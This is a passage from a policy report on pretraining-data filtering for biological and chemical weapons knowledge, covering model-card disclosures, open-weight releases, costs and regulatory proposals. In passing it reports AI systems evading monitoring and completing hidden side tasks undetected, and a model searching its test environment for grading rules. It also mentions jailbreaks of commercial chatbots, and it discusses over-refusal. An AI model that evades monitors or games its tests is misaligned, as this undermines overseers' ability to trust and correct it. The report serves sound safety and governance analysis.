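Anyone can download gpt-oss, prompt it and train it further. An outsider could fine-tune it on published virology papers and measure how quickly it improves. But without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, they could not tell how much the filter affected the result, and they have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the filter removed.

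### Other open-weight releases

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models commonly estimated potential harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues give early versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Refusal rates are a poor measure of what a model could do once someone had removed the refusals.

Developers were already filtering training data. Maiwald and colleagues describe the practice as widely used in production models, citing the Llama 3 report and a 2025 report from the Gemma team. Such filtering does not necessarily target weapons knowledge. For instance, the filtering Meta described to Thorn was meant to keep child sexual abuse material out of Llama's training data.

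The American company Thinking Machines released its Inkling model in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the decision much as OpenAI explained gpt-oss. Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

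Thinking Machines is more explicit than OpenAI about the limits of refusals. It says an open-weight developer cannot treat them as a durable safeguard. It also thinks filtering could work in biology, where a model may learn particular findings, such as which conditions or reagents work, from specific documents. But it calls data curation an open research question and does not give it as a reason for releasing Inkling.

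Inkling's documentation gives little information about what the company removed. In his blog post *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he expected from an American developer, and the separate document on training data even shorter, with "almost nothing of interest in it".

Refusals are still prominent in newer releases. The main safety result in the abstract of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests while complying with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection AI trained the 501-billion-parameter model on 23.8 trillion tokens and says it took care to preserve valuable science, mathematics and code when it selected the data. This is a normal commercial aim, but it could conflict with a weapons filter, because the text such a filter is meant to remove may look much like the text a data team wants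 to keep.

Open-weight models generally do worse than the best hosted ones even at refusing. On *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to hazardous biology requests, gpt-oss-120b scored 47.1% for refusals, the best result for an open-weight model. Z.AI's GLM 5.2 scored 33.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 5.6%, the lowest of any model. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 were also near the bottom. These scores do not show whether the developers filtered their data, because a model may refuse requests it could answer well or comply with requests it lacks the knowledge to answer.

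Testing that might distinguish these cases is rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four testing approaches suited to open-weight models and found that only one family met all four, while most met none.

### A risk framework for open weights

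In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework as a companion to a more general one that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. The general framework often assumes that a developer can control access to its model, monitor use or withdraw a release. In the companion, Tse and colleagues adapt the general framework's six stages for developers who can't.

| Stage | What changes for open weights |
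|---|---|
| Risk identification | Developers consider how release makes misuse and accidents more likely. |
| Risk thresholds | A lower level of capability may count as dangerous. |
| Risk analysis | Developers test versions that an attacker has modified, as well as the original. |
| Risk evaluation | Developers decide between full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension. |
| Risk mitigation | More of the work happens before release, and some moves to hosting platforms. |
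| Risk governance | Responsibilities extend to companies that adapt, host or build on the model. |

The change to thresholds strengthens the case for filtering. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh a model's capability together with how people might deploy it, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. Open weights increase the risks from deployment and misuse, so a capability that is tolerable in a hosted model may not be tolerable in an open one. Filtering might therefore determine whether a company can publish the weights, even if it would make no difference to whether the company can offer a hosted version.

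Tse and colleagues argue for curating training data on the grounds that a user cannot "reactivate" a capability the model never learned. They accept that a search tool can still supply what the model lacks. They also say that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capabilities, or how to identify that content reliably in very large datasets, so they recommend other defences as well.

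They also recommend retesting a model after any material change to its training data, its tools or how the developer releases it. This would make sense for a company that relies on a filter, because adding a new collection of scientific papers could accidentally reintroduce content the filter had removed.

Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as their example of a cautious release. Selected security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The example concerns the order of access, and they do not use it to show how a developer should filter.

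Developers may eventually not have to choose between a filtered and an unfiltered model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer could remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated the technique only at small scale.

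### Biology models and access to the data

Some AI models are trained on DNA or protein sequences rather than text. Scientists use them to study mutations and design proteins, and developers typically publish the weights. Filtering is already the usual safeguard for these models. Evo 2 was trained on genomes, and its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, out of the training data. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins, and the resulting model was substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but nearly as good with other proteins.

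Evo 2 also shows why it matters to have a model trained on unfiltered data for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues cite an experiment by Black and colleagues, who fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes its developers had excluded. The fine-tuning improved some of the abilities that could be misused. But nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed if its original training data had included those genomes, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost ability came back.

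Maiwald and colleagues had unfiltered versions of their own protein models, so they could measure how much fine-tuning a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one. This took little computation at every size they tested, but the amount rose as the models grew. On predicting hidden parts of viral proteins, the model with 3 billion parameters needed at least 30 times as much computation to recover as the one with 150 million. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse with non-viral proteins. If the trend continued, recovery might take a lot of computation for much larger models, but the test covered too small a range of sizes to tell. The filter's protection was also uneven, with almost no effect on the largest model's ability to predict mutations in proteins from the influenza family.

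An attacker would also need the data that the filter had removed, so restricting access to the most dangerous data could keep filtering effective for longer. More than 100 researchers endorsed such a scheme, called Biosecurity Data Levels, in *Science* in February 2026. According to Newsmax, they want governments to control access to a "narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", much as governments already do with sensitive health records. Most biological data would remain open.

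Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the paper, said voluntary filtering by developers is not enough. Some developers have chosen not to train on virology data, but if the data stays on the internet, other people can train a published model on it. She wants legitimate researchers to have access without letting anyone download the data anonymously. Developers also have no expert-backed list of dangerous datasets, she said, so each has to decide for itself what to leave out. A shared classification could give them a clearer basis for filtering.

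The proposal's focus on new data is an important limit. Governments could not easily withdraw sequences already in public databases, and a language model can also learn biology from widely copied papers and textbooks. Guerra told Axios that openly available biological tools and data worry her more than those held by drug companies, which already restrict access (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)). Controls on new data would help most with hazards that scientists have not yet discovered or published.

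## What system cards and model cards disclose about filtering

Developers rarely disclose in recent model cards or system cards whether they filtered a particular model's data. Anthropic covers filtering in one general sentence, which it repeats from model to model. Reflection AI gives more detail about its open-weight model Beam, but it defers filtering for individual harms until future models.

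### One sentence for several models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated text. Developers use classifiers to sort documents by language, subject and quality as well as by danger, so readers can't tell from this description whether Anthropic removed any text about weapons.

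Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and again for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, still lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

OpenAI says in its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 that its data pipeline includes "rigorous filtering". "Rigorous" is OpenAI's own assessment, and readers would need figures to judge whether it is fair.

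Anthropic knows how to filter for weapons knowledge, because Chen and colleagues did it in their experiment, but readers can't tell from its general sentence about filtering whether the company uses the method on the models it sells. Among the legal disclosures, OpenAI's Californian statement refers readers to the cards, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives their web address.

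The table compares how developers describe filtering for five models. It leaves out the newest cards from Google, Meta and xAI, whose wording on filtering is unconfirmed.

| Model | Description of filtering | Content identified | Amount removed, error rate or measured effect | Role in the risk judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | One general sentence | Duplicates | None given | Unconfirmed |
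| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | One general sentence | Duplicates | None given | Not mentioned in the executive summary |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | One general sentence | Duplicates | None given | Unconfirmed |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Reuse of an earlier model's filters | CBRN weapons | None given in the card | Not clearly credited |
| Beam (November 2026) | A short section | Duplicates, personal data, sexual content | None given | In the general conclusion, but not in the decisions on biological and chemical weapons |

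Two of the five descriptions give more detail than a general sentence, and both are for open-weight models. The sample is small, but the pattern makes some sense because a developer that publishes its weights has fewer other safeguards to describe.

### Why Anthropic's risk judgement can leave filtering out

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is more permissive, and Anthropic offers it directly only to people and organisations it has vetted.

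Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1 has reached its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, which means the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model has not reached the second threshold, CB-2, which is for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. According to the executive summary, Anthropic responds to the risk by giving Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

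So Anthropic's filtering, whatever it removed, did not keep the model below CB-1. Filtering might have helped keep it below CB-2, but the summary contains no evidence of this.

The two-product arrangement also gives Anthropic a commercial reason not to filter the knowledge out of its pretraining data, since a filter would affect both products. Anthropic's vetted customers include life scientists, and the company reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its internal and partner life-science benchmarks.

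Anthropic's wording suggests that it does not count filtering as a safeguard in this context. It says it sometimes tests Mythos 5.1 because this version "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". If Anthropic had filtered weapons knowledge out of the pretraining data and counted that as a safeguard, this description would be wrong, because Mythos 5.1 would also have been trained on the filtered data. But the wording may just be loose, because Anthropic says elsewhere in the card that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards".

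Developers sometimes say they avoided training a model specifically in a dangerous skill. This is easy to confuse with filtering, but a developer can avoid such training and still leave material on the skill, such as hacking manuals, in the pretraining data. Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5's skill in cybersecurity probably comes from its general abilities "rather than targeted training". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that he thinks that model is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training.

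### What Reflection AI filtered for Beam

Beam is Reflection AI's first open-weight model. According to FutureSearch, Reflection AI opened early access on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them. The technical report is dated November.

In a short section on filtering for safety, Reflection AI says it removed duplicate and near-duplicate text to make the model less likely to memorise passages. It also removed or redacted certain personal data, including sensitive details that could identify someone, and filtered out sexual content. It says future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms".

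Reflection AI's disclosure is fairly candid. It says what the company filtered and what it still plans to do, so readers can infer that Beam's data did not go through a dedicated filter for biological or chemical weapons. None of the measures described is likely to reduce a model's knowledge of these weapons.

The summaries elsewhere in the report are less careful. In the introduction, Reflection AI says it "filtered harmful content", which a reader could easily take to include weapons manuals. In the safety conclusion, it gives "targeted pretraining filtering" as one of the reasons Beam refuses harmful requests so often. Removing duplicates, personal data and pornography seems unlikely to teach a model to refuse to help with a weapon. The later training against harmful requests is a much more likely cause.

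It is also somewhat unclear whether the filters covered midtraining. Reflection AI says it applied them while preparing the pretraining data, and does not mention the midtraining data in that section. Beam's midtraining included science and what the report's contents page calls "other niche knowledge", so a weapons filter would need to cover that stage too.

### Detailed figures for quality, none for safety

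Reflection AI discloses much more about the filters it used to make Beam more capable. It began with 245 billion web pages and removed exact duplicates, which left 97 billion documents. It then divided these by subject and cleaned each group separately, because standard quality rules would have discarded 80–88% of the text it eventually kept from technical web pages.

Reflection AI published how much of its web text on science and engineering each processing step removed. The text started at 6.9 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut it to 4.0 trillion, simple rules about features such as document length cut it to 3.4 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 2.3 trillion, about a third of the original amount.

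| Fact | Quality filters | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Separate rules for mathematics, code, science and general English | Duplicates, personal data and sexual content |
| Share removed | Given for each subject and step | Not given |
| Classifier accuracy | 0.949 on a sample of ordinary web pages | Not given |
| Effect on the model | 1.35 times the training efficiency of a public classifier | Not given |

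The accuracy figure is for the English quality classifier. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the two public classifiers that Reflection AI tested scored 0.595 and 0.664.

Reflection AI calculates the efficiency figure by training a series of smaller models with and without a proposed change. It then works out how much computation the original recipe would need to match each changed model, and divides this by the computation the changed model used. A ratio above 1 means the change helped. This method would also be well suited to testing a weapons filter.

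For a weapons filter, a developer would want a ratio far below 1 on text about weapons and close to 1 on everything else. Suppose a filtered model uses 300 units of computation but predicts virology text only as well as an unfiltered model that used 10. The ratio is 10/300, or one-thirtieth. Rathi and Radford would call this a 30-fold slowdown, and they found a slowdown of about that size for document filtering of medical text.

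Reflection AI says it has to test every change to its pretraining recipe in this way. It may therefore already know how much its safety filters reduce performance, and it could measure the effect of a future weapons filter without training a second full-size model.

### What Beam's test scores suggest

Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on four tests of biological knowledge. The human baselines come from experts who took each test, usually on questions in their own fields.

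| Test | Subject | Beam | Human experts | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory virology | 52% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 61% | 31% | 1st |

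An effective weapons filter should produce roughly the opposite pattern, with a model doing worse on dangerous pathogens than its general biology performance would suggest. Beam's ranking on pathogens is uncertain, because the test has only 100 questions and the top five models scored within about one point of each other. But its results show no sign of the weakness on pathogens that a filter would have caused.

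A reader could easily make the opposite mistake with the chemistry results. Beam scored 62.4% on the chemistry part of WMDP, while the 13 models' scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. If Reflection AI had described a chemical weapons filter, this relatively low score might have looked like evidence that the filter worked, when Beam may just have learned less chemistry.

Reflection AI rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons, meaning Beam does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models. For biology, it relied on the knowledge tests, tests of refusals, tests in which the model used software tools, and a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten who used Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used Kimi K3. Reflection AI did not cite filtering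 in either rating, which is reasonable given what it had filtered.

### Training data and odd behaviour

A card can also disclose how training data affected a model's behaviour. In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic reportedly traced odd behaviour in an early version of the model to research transcripts about misaligned AI in its training data, and described its response. This would be more useful than a general sentence about filtering because it links specific documents to a specific effect.

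It would still be a diagnosis after the fact, and to confirm it Anthropic would need to compare the model with one trained without the transcripts. Tice and colleagues made a similar comparison with smaller models. Before post-training, documents about misbehaving AI led to worse choices only in scenarios that matched the documents. Such documents may therefore matter most when they closely resemble the situations a model later faces. Transcripts of conversations with an AI system could resemble those situations more closely than most science fiction does.

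Filtering for this purpose can be simple if the documents are easy to recognise. Researchers who publish such transcripts can include a "canary string", a unique code that developers can search for before training. This works only if the researchers add the code, other websites keep it when they copy the text, and developers search for it.

Anthropic's newer cards still describe reviews of training data, but apparently from a later stage of training. The "Training data review" section of the Fable 5.1 card has three parts, on signs that the model detects when a grader is assessing it, on computer-use environments, and on cheating and lying in reinforcement learning. The headings suggest a review of training tasks rather than pretraining documents.

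Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Tice and colleagues suggested filtering out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, so it would be useful to know whether Anthropic removed such discussions from the pretraining data.

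The problem could also grow over time. Mythos 5.1's knowledge extends to June 2026, so its training data could include published accounts of how earlier models misbehaved, including Anthropic's own system cards. Open-weight developers face the same problem. Reflection AI found that Beam sometimes searched its test environment for files that might contain grading rules or expected answers. The searches found nothing useful, and Reflection AI did not link this behavior to any training data.

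### What a reader would need to know

Before crediting a filter with making a model safer, a reader would need five facts.

1. **Scope.** The developer should identify the subjects it filtered, the kinds of data it covered and the training stages. SecureBio has a taxonomy of biological information for both refusals and data filtering, which is the basis of the BioTIER benchmark. A developer could cite the categories it used without publishing the documents.
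2. **Error rates.** The developer should estimate how much dangerous material the classifier missed and how much harmless material it removed, preferably with separate figures for web pages, scientific papers and other languages.
3. **Share removed.** This should include the share of the relevant subject as well as of the whole dataset. Removing 1% of all text could mean removing a large part of virology.
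4. **Comparison with an unfiltered model.** A pair of smaller models would do if a full-size pair is too expensive. The developer should report the loss in harmless biology as well as in dangerous knowledge.
5. **Results after further training.** For an open-weight model, the developer should report how much relevant text and computation it took to restore the missing ability. It should also test the model with a search tool.

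No single fact on the list is enough to judge a filter. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, of which a million are dangerous, and the classifier flags 95% of the dangerous documents and 1% of the harmless ones. The filter then removes 950,000 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones, together about 1.1% of the dataset.

The developer could truthfully report that it caught 95% of the dangerous material and lost only 1.1% of its data, even though more than nine-tenths of what it removed was harmless and 50,000 dangerous documents remain. Training may also use those documents more than once. Beam's training run went through its science and engineering text 2.1 times on average, because Reflection AI gave extra weight to material it considered valuable. Only tests of the trained model can show whether the remaining documents are enough for it to learn what the filter was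 supposed to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues published most of these facts about their research models, so disclosing them is possible in principle. The last two would cost a commercial developer the most, but it could publish the first three from records it should already have.

### Reasons to keep the details private

The usual objection to disclosure is that data preparation is a trade secret. This is a fair reason to withhold some details, since a company may have spent years working out which sources to use and how to clean them, and a rival could copy its methods cheaply.

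The commercial argument for secrecy is weaker for the results of a safety filter. Reflection AI published how much text each quality filter removed and how accurate its main classifier was, even though quality filtering affects how well a model sells much more than safety filtering does. It still withheld parts of its method, such as its software for extracting text from web pages, which it calls proprietary. Reflection AI may have unusual reasons to be open, because it is a newcomer trying to persuade people to build on its model. But its report shows that a developer can publish a filter's results without disclosing its full method.

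The case for secrecy is better for what a filter missed. A keyword list partly lists dangerous subjects, and examples of missed documents would show attackers what the model is likely to know. For an open-weight model, a detailed account of what the filter removed could be worse, because it would show attackers which data to collect for fine-tuning.

Most of the five facts do not require that level of detail. A developer can report that its classifier missed 5% of dangerous biology documents without identifying any of them. Developers can also publish an assessment without its most sensitive parts. For its trial with novices, Reflection AI worked with a company that omitted several important steps from the scoring guide so that the guide would not help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic publishes its Risk Report in redacted form. A developer could likewise publish overall error rates and show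 the missed documents only to the AI Office or a trusted evaluator.

Companies may also have less respectable reasons. Publishing an error rate means admitting that some dangerous material got through, and critics could quote that admission after an incident. A specific claim is also easier to disprove than a general one. A developer that measured its filter might find that the filter had achieved little, as OpenAI's researchers did when they looked for the effect of giving gpt-oss less biology data.

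These concerns are understandable, but they leave readers unable to distinguish a company with a good filter from one with a poor filter or none. This also hurts companies with good filters, which cannot expect much credit for work that their competitors can describe in the same words.

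## How outside expectations reach a pretraining team

Pretraining teams finish most of their data work months before anyone writes a model card or a risk report. A framework, code or law can change the data only if it influences the team before that work is done. Outside expectations have influenced data work in time for child sexual abuse material. For weapons knowledge, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an outside expectation leading a company to adopt a filter, although outside pressure has often changed the safeguards companies add later.

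### Legal exposure and formal reports

Legal exposure influences developers most when the content itself is illegal. LAION took its image datasets offline after researchers found child sexual abuse material in them, and Google reports any such material it finds while preparing training data to the authorities. China's sampling tests probably have a similar effect on the content they cover, because named managers sign the results.

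Weapons-related biology is mostly legal to publish and to train on. According to Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, no US federal law requires AI companies to restrict requests for help with weapons. The same article describes a case where even strong government pressure was resolved by repairing the protections on finished models. The US Commerce Department restricted the use of two Anthropic models abroad, and Anthropic responded by suspending all access to both. The department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic said it had removed the methods people used to get around the safeguards.

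Fear of lawsuits can also make companies say less about their data. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies avoid revealing pretraining details partly because of copyright risks. A company that documents its filter thoroughly also creates a record of what it trained on, which its lawyers may not want.

A report that needs approval could in principle affect the data team's work, since whoever signs it needs evidence that the model is safe. The best-documented example is Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. In its report on that decision, Anthropic says these standards are meant to make models harder to misuse and to protect their weights from theft. A company can do both after pretraining.

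An anonymous forum commenter has claimed that Anthropic also filtered CBRN material from Opus 4's data to try to keep the model below the threshold. If true, this would be the clearest case of a safety framework changing pretraining data. In the system card, Anthropic mentions only general cleaning and filtering methods for the training data, which neither confirms the claim nor rules it out.

### Rivals, scores, customers and testers

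Competition gives developers little reason to filter. If a company justifies a release by comparing the model with rival models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a rival's weak filter can even give the company a reason not to build a better filter of its own.

Public scores have had no visible effect on weapons filters either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index once gave developers a point for explaining how they filtered harmful data, but they could earn it by describing a filter they already had. Other tests measure whether models refuse dangerous requests, so companies work on improving refusals. For example, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) mentions a report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biology prompts. Google told the Times that its newest models would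 no longer answer the more serious of the questions it had been shown.

Customers could ask what a developer removed from its pretraining data, and the EU Code gives companies that build on a model some right to know. But the customers who have spoken up about biology mostly want fewer restrictions. There is no sign that any customer has persuaded a developer to filter out weapons knowledge.

Outside testers have had more influence, but usually on the finished model. The microbiologist David Relman tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company, and the chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it. He told a newspaper that the company then added some guardrails, which he thought were insufficient. The outside reviewers of gpt-oss changed some training data, but only the data OpenAI used to make a deliberately dangerous version for testing.

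The LAION case went differently because the researchers could inspect the dataset. This suggests that auditors are most likely to influence the part of development they can see, and that those who see only the model will mostly recommend changes to the model.

### What companies say about their choice

OpenAI said it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data to make the model safer, and the DALL·E 2 team said it filtered data to avoid having to make its model forget things later. Neither explanation mentions a law, a code or a safety framework.

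The most detailed public account of a decision not to rely on filtering comes from Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. In a post on X, he wrote that the company had looked into filtering material on chemical and biological weapons out of training data and decided it was not the right fit. Removing only the most specific material had fairly small effects, and broader filtering had mixed results. He thought effective filtering would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that models would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, partly because staff can update them when someone finds a new way around them.

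This is more pessimistic than the account Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave of their experiment. The two accounts are compatible, since the one-third reduction Chen and colleagues reported might be too small to affect a release decision. But Wei gave no figures for the size of the models, the amount of text removed or the loss in useful science. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic tested a strong filter and found it inadequate, or judged from weaker experiments that further work was not worthwhile.

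Wei left open the possibility that filtering makes sense for other risks. For example, a developer could filter out papers on how to control AI systems, which customers would miss less.

### A late discovery

An example with invented dates and costs shows why timing matters. A company finalizes its pretraining data in month 0 and finishes pretraining in month 4. In month 6, tests show that the model could meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. The safety report is due in month 8, when the company also plans to release the model. Pretraining costs $100 million, post-training costs $10 million, and the company expects to earn $20 million a month after release.

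| Option | Work begins | Extra spending | Report ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before pretraining | Month −3 | $3 million | Month 8 |
| Build a filter and retrain | Month 6 | $113 million | Month 16 |
| Add classifiers and refusal training | Month 6 | $4 million, then $1 million a month | Month 8 |

The $3 million pays for building the filter, running it and comparing small models trained with and without it. If the company waits until month 6, it needs two months to build the filter and four to repeat pretraining. Post-training and testing take another two months, and the report takes two more. The company also loses eight months of sales, worth $160 million.

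Anyone trying to meet the month 8 deadline would choose classifiers and refusals, which is a sensible decision in month 6. If a rule applies only from month 6 on, developers will keep making that decision, even when the rule lists filtering first among its examples.

The early filter looks cheapest, but the company has to pay for it before knowing whether it will be needed. Suppose the model will run only on the company's own servers. In month −3, the company estimates a 70% chance that an unfiltered model would cross the danger threshold, and a 20% chance that the filter would prevent this. If the filter succeeds, the company saves the $22 million that classifiers and refusal training would cost over 18 months. The expected saving is 0.7 × 0.2 × $22 million, or about $3.1 million. That is barely more than the filter costs, and losing a few biotechnology customers would cancel the gain.

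Suppose the company wants to publish the weights and values the release at $50 million. Classifiers and refusal training would not be enough to make that release safe. The expected benefit of an early filter is 0.7 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $7 million, so the filter is worth buying. After month 6, filtering would no longer be worthwhile because the company would have to spend $113 million on retraining for a one-in-five chance of a release worth $50 million. It would probably keep the model on its own servers or, if its rules are weak, publish it anyway.

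These sums leave out the harm from an attack, most of which would fall on people outside the company. Including that harm could justify filtering the hosted model too. This is the main argument for imposing a duty from outside, since a company that counts only its own gains and losses has too little reason to filter.

### Moving the decision earlier

The EU Code requires signatories to plan mitigations for each risk tier and to estimate when they will reach the next one. Companies can sometimes anticipate reaching a threshold. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level for biological risk.

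Foresight did not obviously lead to data filtering, though. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent the following month, Fortune (2025) described its safeguards as refusals, systems for flagging and blocking risky content, faster responses to problems, and monitoring. OpenAI may have filtered the data as well, but in public it emphasised protections that it could add after pretraining.

A forecast is more likely to change the training data if the people who prepare the data have to respond to the forecast before training starts. In the example, the company could make its forecast in month −6. By month −3, the data team would audit the corpus for weapons-related biology and begin testing filters on small models. In month −1, a named manager would approve the dataset and record whether the company had filtered it and why.

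The manager might reasonably decide that classifiers are enough for the hosted model, but the record for the open-weight model would have to include a safeguard that still works after strangers download the weights. A company that hasn't decided whether to publish the weights should plan as if it will, because it can still keep a model trained on filtered data on its servers, but it can't filter the data after training without retraining the model.

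A company may also get a second chance to filter data during the run. If it tests unfinished versions of the model in month 2, it could still remove dangerous documents from the midtraining data, which the model is trained on last. This would not undo what the model had already learned, but it might keep out some of the most technical material.

### The case for leaving biology in

Developers have strong reasons to keep biology knowledge in their models, and some of the pressure to do so comes from public health. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI executives were reluctant to have models refuse large numbers of biology questions because health workers and drug researchers rely on them. Executives told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Anthropic's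 restrictions on Claude reportedly interfered with researchers' work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

Both cases concern refusals, but they make filtering look less attractive. Anthropic could give the agency's researchers a version of the model with fewer restrictions, possibly within hours. If it had filtered the relevant virology out of the training data, it would have no such version to give them unless it had trained one in advance.

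Anthropic accepts some loss of usefulness. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, told The New York Times that it tolerates "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". According to *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, Anthropic's Fable model passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer for those subjects. Anthropic can reverse either choice if it proves too strict.

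Some biosecurity experts want companies to withhold much more. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, thinks they should censor a wider range of biology and share it only with approved users. A developer could do this by training a filtered model for the public and a less filtered one for vetted scientists. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and says training two separate frontier models would be prohibitively expensive.

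The cost would be much lower if a developer could train the missing material back in later, as Rathi and Radford suggest in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The developer would still have to maintain and test both models.

Anthropic and the research company AE Studio developed an alternative to filtering called GRAM. It adds a removable group of neurons for each sensitive subject and lets only that group learn from text on the subject. With four subjects, one training run produced a model that could be given any of 16 combinations of knowledge by removing different groups. Removing a group worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will, so companies can't yet rely on it to avoid the tradeoff between filtering and usefulness.

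### Testing costs and cheaper substitutes

Testing a filter on small models is affordable. At $4 per chip-hour, training a pair of models like those of Tice and colleagues would cost about $160,000. Training a second copy of gpt-oss-120b at the same rate would cost about $8.4 million, and training a second copy of a leading commercial model would presumably cost far more.

Labelling training data also gets harder as the model being trained gets larger. Rathi and Radford identified medical text using models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company training the most capable model yet has no stronger model to label its data, so it may need more help from human experts.

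Classifiers on a finished model are easier to test and improve than pretraining filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an updated version increased refusals by only 0.38% and needed moderate extra computation. A newer version is more efficient. When a framework or code requires only "appropriate" safeguards, a company can satisfy it with these classifiers and avoid the uncertainty of filtering.

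Other safeguards are imperfect substitutes for data filtering. Anthropic acknowledges in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Researchers at Cisco got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends. Filtering could reduce what people obtain when other safeguards fail, but a company will find that benefit hard to demonstrate in a report that already describes several working safeguards.

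### Proposals for stronger duties

The smallest useful change would be to require any company that does not filter its pretraining data to explain why. The EU Code already takes this approach to some security measures. Companies might write the same vague paragraph for every model, with phrases as broad as the "harmful content" that Reflection AI said it had filtered for Beam. To be useful, the explanation would have to cover specific dangers, the results of small-scale tests, and the safeguards that would remain if the weights became public. The company would also have to write it before pretraining, because by month 8 it could say that it was too late to filter.

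*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes requiring developers above a certain size to disclose their pretraining and post-training data to a government auditor, along with its sources, composition and filtering methods. An auditor who saw this information at the start could raise concerns before the company spent $100 million on training.

The main difficulty is that few governments have staff who could assess such large and technical datasets. Companies would also worry about leaks, and some of the data belongs to suppliers or contains personal information. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest secure systems for submitting reports and an exemption for smaller developers. A more modest version might let auditors search the data on the company's own computers without receiving a copy.

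They also propose making filtering itself mandatory, with government agencies setting the criteria and auditors checking compliance. They argue that the EU AI Act already provides some basis for this, but that claim seems too strong because the Code treats filtering as optional. They acknowledge that filtering at scale with language models could be expensive, and suggest using smaller, specialised models instead.

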